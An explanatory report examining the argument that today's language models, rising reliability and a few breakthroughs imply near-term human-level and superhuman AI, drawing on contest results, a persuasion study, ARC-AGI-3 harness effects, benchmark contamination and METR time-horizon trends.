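# From today's language models to human-level and superhuman AI: the extrapolation, its reliability forecast and the breakthroughs it assumes

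## The argument and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that could do more or less the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have wanted to build one since AI research began, but for decades each working system could do only one kind of task, such as playing chess. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose models, meaning that one trained model can do many kinds of task. Such a model learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can then draft a contract, find a bug in a program or work through a physics problem.

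Many people now expect these models to lead to AGI within a few years, and the heads of the leading AI companies are among them. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by Benjamin Todd for an organisation that gives career advice, collects their statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for instance, spoke of ten years in autumn 2024 and of only a few years in June 2026. A common argument for this view starts from what the models can do today and extends the line:

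1. General-purpose language models already beat top humans at some cognitive tasks.
2. Their reliability, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, will climb from about 90 percent to 99.9999 percent.
3. Whatever they still lack will come soon, through more computing power and data, through techniques that researchers already know, or through a few breakthroughs.
4. So human-level general AI is near, and superhuman general AI will follow.

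The figure of 99.9999 percent puts a number on the looser expectation that models will become reliable enough to work without anyone checking them. It does not come from any particular forecaster.

The word "near" in the conclusion depends mostly on the word "soon" in the claim about what models still lack. Present performance has no date attached to it, and the reliability forecast sets a target but no rate. The failure rate has to fall tenfold five times, which takes five years at one such cut a year and fifteen years at one every three years. Even a perfectly reliable system would not be general if there were kinds of work it could not do at all. Someone could therefore accept both the present performance and the reliability forecast and still think human-level general AI is decades away, because they believe one missing ability needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

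### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers automatically. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. A scoring rule compares the prediction with the real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable. This process repeats trillions of times.

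The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimates that training a leading model takes roughly 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, the same work would take around a billion years. He also explains that learning to predict text produces a broadly capable model because the text comes from people doing many different things, and predicting it well requires some ability at each.

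The habit of extrapolating began with pretraining. Each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of computation) has brought a steady gain on many tests, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. They are patterns observed in data, and no underlying law guarantees them. Aguirre adds that the link between compute and performance is dependable for clearly defined measures but much looser for general abilities, where it is hard to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

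A model fresh from pretraining imitates the internet, including text that nobody would want from an assistant. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are graded and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make well-graded outputs more likely. At first, people did the grading by picking the more helpful of several answers. In 2024 a newer form took off, in which the model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a piece of mathematics, writes out a chain of reasoning, and is reinforced if the final answer is correct. This training makes models more reliable, but it only works if they are already somewhat reliable. According to 80,000 Hours, it did not work before 2023 because models got single steps of reasoning wrong so often that they almost never reached the right answer, which left nothing to reinforce.

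The gains were quick. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others mostly cannot, OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than random guessing in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI's o1, which had this training, scored about 70 percent. But the method needs checkable answers, which are easy to get in mathematics and code and harder to get in business strategy and prose. Training still works to some degree in those harder areas, for example by having one model grade another's answers, but it takes longer and costs more.

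Developers can also improve results without changing the model's weights. They can use more computation at answer time, by letting the model reason for longer or by running it many times and taking the most common answer. Aguirre describes a slightly more elaborate arrangement, in which one copy of a model proposes several solutions to a mathematical problem, a second checks each of them, and a third writes up the result. Such methods can make a model somewhat more dependable, but they can require hundreds or thousands of times more computation. Developers can also add tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, along with scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools and keeps a record of what has happened. A model with scaffolding can work as an agent, which makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and revises the plan, repeating these steps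 until it reaches the goal or gives up.

The model's weights do not change while it is in use. An agent may keep notes, but it does not get better at a job by doing it, the way a new employee does. Continual learning is lasting improvement of this kind without a new training run. It is one of the abilities people most often mean when they talk about missing breakthroughs.

### Human-level, superhuman and jagged

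In this report, human-level general AI means a system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a skilled human. Superhuman general AI means a system that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Both standards are high, and many people use "AGI" to mean a different one.

Aguirre finds "human level" hard to define for two reasons. People differ enormously in what they can do, so there is no single level to reach. Ability also has many dimensions, and a machine need not have the same mix of strengths as a person, so a system will be far above us in some respects and well below us in others. He therefore defines several levels. Human-competitive systems do a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person. Expert-competitive systems do most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy. Full AGI does essentially everything at or beyond the level of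 top experts, and superintelligence goes further. Full AGI in this sense is closer to the superhuman bar than to the human-level one, since, as he notes, no human has that kind of intelligence.

Other sources use different thresholds. 80,000 Hours means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted the report, and researchers directed and checked it. The choice of threshold greatly affects the forecast. In a survey of AI researchers that the report discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

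Differences over definitions don't explain the whole dispute. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about timing even when they agree on the definition. Sarma and colleagues examine the sources of this disagreement, starting with the limits of current methods.

Researchers call the profile of today's models jagged because the models are superhuman at some tasks and below ordinary human level at others. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, proposed the label "Jagged AGI" for such models in a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his blog. Mollick thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be trusted. His description fairly summarizes the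 argument's opening premise and its main qualification.

Reliability is the share of attempts at a stated task that succeed. Some researchers also use the word for consistency between repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the question, or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). These are separate properties. For example, a model that always fails the same tenth of the questions and a model that fails a random tenth each time are equally reliable by the first definition, but only the first model's failures are predictable.

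A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made the measure well known. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models of September 2026 had a horizon above 16 hours at 50 percent success and of about three hours at 80 percent. So "about 90 percent reliable" is meaningless unless the tasks and their length are specified.

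### The arithmetic of nines

Engineers count reliability in nines. One nine is 90 percent, two nines are 99 percent, and six are 99.9999 percent. Each extra nine divides the failure rate by ten. At 90 percent a system fails on 100,000 attempts in every million, and at 99.9999 percent it fails on one. The forecast is therefore for a 100,000-fold drop in the failure rate, even though the two percentages look close.

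Very high reliability matters mostly because long tasks have many steps. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 0.999999 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

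The same formula gives the number of steps at which a system has an even chance of finishing a task. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, that number is between six and seven. At 99 percent it is 69, and at 99.9999 percent it is about 693,000. Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task needs each step to go right about 97 percent of the time to succeed half the time. People do such tasks constantly, so he concludes that we underestimate how reliable we are.

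80,000 Hours uses the same arithmetic to explain why progress can look sudden. Finding and booking a hotel takes tens of steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 20 steps about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes them 82 percent of the time. That improvement turns the model from a novelty into something people would pay for, and users who see only the finished booking will think the model has improved suddenly.

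But the formula depends on its assumptions, and real work departs from them in both directions. Sometimes one error does ruin everything, as the formula assumes. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a simulated card game in which a language model played the hands and early runs passed 37 percent of the time. If the model miscounted the player's total on the third card, every later decision rested on a wrong number.

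But an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it. If an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage. Its effective success rate per step is then 99.9 percent, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Errors can also cluster. Suppose an agent misreads one assignment in ten, gets every step of that assignment wrong, and makes no other errors. It gets 90 percent of its steps right, and the formula therefore gives it almost no chance of finishing a 100-step task, but it will finish nine tasks in ten however long they are. Calculating the success rate on long tasks from the rate on short ones therefore also requires knowing how errors cluster and how many of them the agent repairs.

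A well-known rule of thumb holds that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, makes this claim in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, and calls a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time "just the first nine". If he is right, reaching 90 percent takes one sixth of the work needed to reach 99.9999 percent. By O'Reilly's account, Tesla spent years on two or three nines. This evidence is one engineer's experience with one very demanding product, and it concerns effort, which a rich industry can increase. It at least shows that the forecast cannot simply assume that the later nines will come as easily as the first.

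### Reliable at what?

The forecast can apply to a single step, a whole task or an entire deployment, meaning everything a system does for a user over some period.

Suppose an insurer has a model handle 10,000 claims a month, each with 100 steps, and that the steps are again independent.

| Where the 99.9999 percent applies | Failures per step | Failures per claim | Chance of any failure in a month |
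|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Each claim | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1% |
| The whole month | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |

With six nines per step, the insurer should expect about one bad claim a month, which most insurers could presumably accept. Six nines for the whole month would require a step that fails once in a trillion tries. The same sentence can express any of these very different forecasts.

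It also matters whether the starting figure of 90 percent refers to whole tasks or single steps. A model that gets 90 percent of its 100-step claims right already gets about 99.9 percent of its steps right. If today's 90 percent refers to whole tasks and the future 99.9999 percent to single steps, per-step reliability has to gain only three nines, rather than five.

It is also not obvious that human-level general AI needs six nines. Skilled people make mistakes, and Aguirre accepts that even his expert-competitive systems may occasionally make a dumb one. The sensible requirement is the reliability that a skilled person achieves on the same work, which will be very high for some jobs and modest for others. The conclusion about human-level AI could therefore come true even if the six-nines forecast fails. The forecast could also come true for tasks that models already do fairly well, without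 any improvement on the tasks at which they mostly fail.

### Todd's version of the argument

Todd's article, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, makes a detailed case for short timelines without relying on the six nines. He bases it on four drivers of progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer thinking at answer time, and better scaffolding for agents. Growing supplies of computing power and researchers support these drivers. By his figures, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times more effective each year. Together, these amount to a twelvefold yearly increase in what he calls effective compute. He expects the drivers to continue until at least 2028.

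He then extends two trends. Revenue from frontier AI is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually, so four more years at that rate would bring it to around $10 trillion. He thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to doing most remote work, though he admits the threshold is an order-of-magnitude guess. He also extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which reaches month-long tasks in 2028. METR's tasks come from coding, AI research and cybersecurity, and a system that could do a month of such work might speed up AI research.

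The dates in 80,000 Hours' version rest partly on Todd's argument that the inputs cannot keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030. Chip factories depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. If its output became the limit, the compute available for AI might grow by about 50 percent a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Electricity and the supply of capable researchers also limit growth. Either AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to fund its own growth and help with the research, or progress slows. Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 percent.

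Todd argues that abilities the four drivers do not supply could come from new ones, because researchers look for a new driver whenever an old one weakens and have found one every year or two. More fundamental advances, such as deep learning itself or the transformer (the network design that language models use), have arrived roughly once a decade. His timetable has room for several attempts if the missing abilities need only another advance like reasoning training. But if continual learning needs something as fundamental as the transformer, he can expect perhaps one such advance by the mid-2030s, and that advance may not solve the problem.

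The strongest objection Todd raises to his own argument is that models may become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but remain poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context, because such work has no quick, checkable answer to train on. Most professional jobs include a lot of this work. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the engineer's output slightly less than doubles, because the other half takes as long as before.

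He replies that models are also improving at messy work. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite, though from a lower starting point, and reasoning training on checkable problems seems to help somewhat in fields such as law. This is evidence that progress doesn't stop where answers can't be checked, but it is weaker evidence about jobs. METR can only use tasks that have a beginning, an end and some way of scoring them, and much of what makes a job hard is the lack of these.

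## What beating top humans at some tasks shows

The first premise is true. Language models have outscored the best human team at a programming contest, matched the best contestants at a mathematics olympiad and changed more minds than champion debaters. People disagree about what these results imply.

### Programming and mathematics contests

At the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students have five hours to write programs that solve a set of hard problems. A program counts only if it passes tests that the teams cannot see. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in the 2025 final, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, as AINews (2025) reports, and an advanced version of Google's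 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. OpenAI says its system received the same PDF of problems as the students, had the same five hours, and submitted its programs to an official contest judge.

Even with the same five-hour limit, a company can run as many copies of a model as it likes, while the students on a team share one computer.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is for contestants under 20. In 2024, Google's system earned a silver-medal score by solving four of the six problems, but it took two to three days. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The olympiad's organisers graded DeepMind's solutions, but three former medallists graded OpenAI's, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding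 Contest*.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu says that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, that its model worked within a time limit and without human help, and that the organisers graded the solutions. An investor, Deedy Das, wrote on LinkedIn that four other models also got full marks when he gave them the questions, but this is weaker evidence because it rests on one person's post.

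Both contests are better evidence than most AI tests because their problems are new, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. But the human competitors are students, and every problem has a solution that its setters already know and that a very good student can find in a few hours, which is rarely true of problems in research mathematics.

### A test without an answer key

Persuasion has no correct answers, so skill at problems with correct answers can't explain an AI's win at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with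 a partner, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The table gives the shift in opinion relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
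| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them won up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching cut the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect that reliably exceeded the AI's.

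The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

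The AI won by fitting more material into the conversation, and there is no sign that it argued better, word for word, than a coached champion. This doesn't weaken the premise for a campaign that needs to persuade people by text, since it would care only about the result and machines really are faster. The draw at equal speed is more relevant to whether the AI has superior judgement, though drawing with champion debaters is still impressive.

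The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced negotiators, or people the listener already trusts, might do better.

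### How this differs from Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Computers have beaten top humans before without general AI following. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Deep Blue combined fast chess-specific search with a formula for judging positions that its engineers had tuned. AlphaGo learned much more on its own, but its network took in a Go position and output a Go move, so it could not attempt other tasks such as draughts or tax law. Its victory was evidence only about Go and about a training method.

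The Decoder reports that the OpenAI models behind the ICPC result had also reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad and at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The persuasion study is even better evidence of generality. It used ordinary commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers turned into persuaders by writing instructions, without building a specialized system.

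A general model's success at one task is therefore some evidence about how it will do at others, which was not true of AlphaGo. The evidence is stronger when the tasks are more alike. Programming contests and mathematics olympiads have a lot in common, and companies have trained their models heavily for both. Some of the contest systems also differed from the products that customers use. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, entered an advanced version of Gemini and said it would build the innovations into later releases.

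The same model can also excel at one task and do very badly at another. Claude Opus 4.6 raised three times as much money per person as professional fundraisers, but it scored 0.5 percent on a set of puzzle games that members of the public could solve within half an hour.

### ARC-AGI-3

Those games make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't given any instructions or told the goal. To win, the player has to try things, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge from the internet should help very little.

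The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and a cap keeps any game's score at or below 100 percent. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.5 percent.

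ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. The gap between AI and the average tester in March was still enormous, with AI at about half a percent, but the tester's comparable score was something under 50 percent rather than 100.

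#### What a harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what the model sees at each turn and what it can carry over to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and works the same way for every company's models. The model can carry over any notes it writes, but not the private reasoning behind them.

OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly under this arrangement, and found that the model was working out the game afresh on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about one sixth as much text.

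In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize tested it both ways. The second harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private set, which the public cannot see:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
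| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On a like-for-like basis, scores rose from 0.5 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent on the same set. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this comparison mixes two tests, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

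Even so, the harness cannot explain most of the progress. Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries, but it scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games. Astra had much the same help and got nearly everything right on harder games.

It is less clear which of Astra's scores is the fairer comparison with people. A human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and the Standard harness removes most of that memory from the model, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human situation. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to cope with the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down. Astra is evidently much worse at this than at playing, and keeping useful notes is a large part of many jobs.

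The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. Other harnesses depend on knowledge of particular games, so scores achieved with them are much weaker evidence of general ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a Duke University harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

Astra also learned the games with little trial and error. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The 99.9 percent run was expensive, at about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

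ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organization says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Where the best models are still weak

The newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe than a failed puzzle. Ethan Mollick, who proposed the label "Jagged AGI", revisited the idea in November 2026 after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and concludes that the model is almost there. Given a single instruction to turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a games console, it worked out how to control the device and wrote six games for it. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but he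 thinks simple errors and invented facts no longer explain the gap.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report on its safety testing of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable but with looser restrictions. Teams used Mythos on difficult scientific problems. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants working on it said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet Anthropic also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

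A scientist who made these mistakes would still be a useful assistant, but we would hesitate to let them choose the project. The mistakes are also hard to catch, because noticing that an idea is unoriginal takes about as much knowledge of the field as the model's output seems to reflect.

Models also remain far from perfect at routine office work, at least as measured by one benchmark. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9 percent in November 2026, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4 and Astra at 41.4, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Without a human score on the same test, we can't tell whether office workers would do better. But Astra had scored about 98 percent on extremely hard mathematics two months earlier, which shows how much a model's performance depends on the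 task.

### From some tasks to nearly all

Language models' abilities tend to improve together. A model that beats its predecessor at mathematics usually also beats it at programming and at answering science questions. This is the best argument for expecting models to go from doing some cognitive work well to doing nearly all of it well.

The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical method gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, k. It then predicts the model's score on that benchmark as

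1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. Models from different years have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common.

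One capability number per model predicts scores fairly well, which suggests that something general is improving, because it would predict them badly if abilities were unrelated. Scores could also rise together partly because companies are working on many abilities at the same time. But the index doesn't show that all abilities are at a similar level. If every model scores close to zero on some kind of work, the method assigns that work a very high difficulty, and the index keeps rising as other scores improve. The index excludes work for which nobody has written a benchmark.

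Scores on hard benchmarks have also risen very quickly. When Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6 percent. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives the same figure, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98. Epoch corrected the set between the two scores, so the tests were not exactly the same, but no plausible correction explains a rise of that size. A forecast based on the 5 percent score that research-level problems were decades away would have been badly wrong.

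#### The tasks that get measured

These results don't support a conclusion about nearly all work, because benchmarks are not a fair sample of it. They include only tasks whose answers can be scored easily and consistently. FrontierMath uses problems whose answers a computer can check, ICPC scores programs with hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-3 has levels that a player either finishes or does not.

Benchmarks and reinforcement learning for reasoning both need checkable answers, so benchmarks contain too many of the tasks on which this training is most effective. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper proposes that current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. On this view, models' uneven performance across fields largely reflects where those two conditions hold.

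Benchmarks drawn from work that is easy to check could overstate models' overall ability. Suppose there are 100 equally important kinds of cognitive work, and 40 of them have answers that are easy to check. If models had mastered 36 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, they would score 90 percent on benchmarks drawn from the checkable work, although they had mastered only 48 percent of the whole.

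The persuasion study is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since there is no exact feedback on whether an argument is good. But it may be an unusually favourable case, because wide knowledge and fast writing turned out to matter most, and language models already had both.

Test problems can also leak into training. ARC Prize kept the official test puzzles for its first two benchmarks private to prevent memorisation. But a company can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train on the correct solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. While testing Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning used ARC's own numbering of the colours, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is harder to explain this way, because the private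 games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. Training on large numbers of invented games could still have helped, and ARC Prize does not say in its account of the result whether OpenAI did that.

Another cautionary case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in public software projects and their fixes are checked by running tests. Companies long quoted its scores as a measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured this ability well. Some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data, which would raise their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which would lower scores. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model could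 lose up to 16 points for correct work. With errors this large in both directions, a difference of a few points between two models meant very little.

Even a perfect software benchmark would leave out finding the problem and deciding that it is worth fixing. Mollick writes that his own test of AGI similarly leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

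#### The record of overcome weaknesses

People who expect AGI soon can reasonably reply that models keep overcoming the weaknesses critics name. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best systems scored below 20 percent on the first ARC benchmark for five years after its release in 2019. After reasoning models arrived, ARC Prize had to replace it with a harder version. The best commercial model had reached only 37.6 percent on that second version when ARC Prize (2025) reported its annual competition results. By the following March, ARC Prize was moving its main effort to a third version, and Astra passed the human baseline on it within six months.

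The designers of these tests have been surprised as well. ARC Prize found that the leading models usually play the ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules. Before the launch, it had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Persuasion followed a similar course. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI systems could not match professional debaters.

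This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a low benchmark score a permanent limit, but a much weaker reason to think that every remaining weakness will be overcome. Nearly all of the famous recoveries happened on benchmarks, because benchmarks are how we detect recoveries and because they give companies a target. Weaknesses that nobody can score may be improving more slowly, and this record would not show whether they are.

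The record of weaknesses that models have overcome also doesn't show how many remain before models can do nearly all cognitive work, or whether any of them needs a method that nobody has invented. Some weaknesses have lasted. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2's poor judgement about what is new and important begins "Like previous models", although those models had also set records on the benchmarks of their day.

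## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

A forecast of 99.9999 percent reliability has to extend some trend. METR's time horizons are the obvious choice because they link a model's success rate to the length of the task and cover models going back to 2019. But METR's data are most informative about tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. The forecast concerns tasks that a model almost never fails, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to those data.

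### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks that a program can score. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs, and reviewers then check the runs for cheating.

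METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The chance is 80 percent when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes.

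The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't imply that the agent could take over two days of an employee's job. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

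### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They said growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives 129 days for the period since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series.

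These estimates differ mainly because they start at different dates, but they lead to different forecasts. In a year, the horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and just over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

The 89-day figure covers the shortest period, and METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) also argues that such fast growth can't last. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. The post expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share.

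### Horizons above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Once a model completes most of these tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest ones, so the estimate depends on a handful of results. The set has few very long tasks, and their human completion times are guessed more often than those of shorter tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

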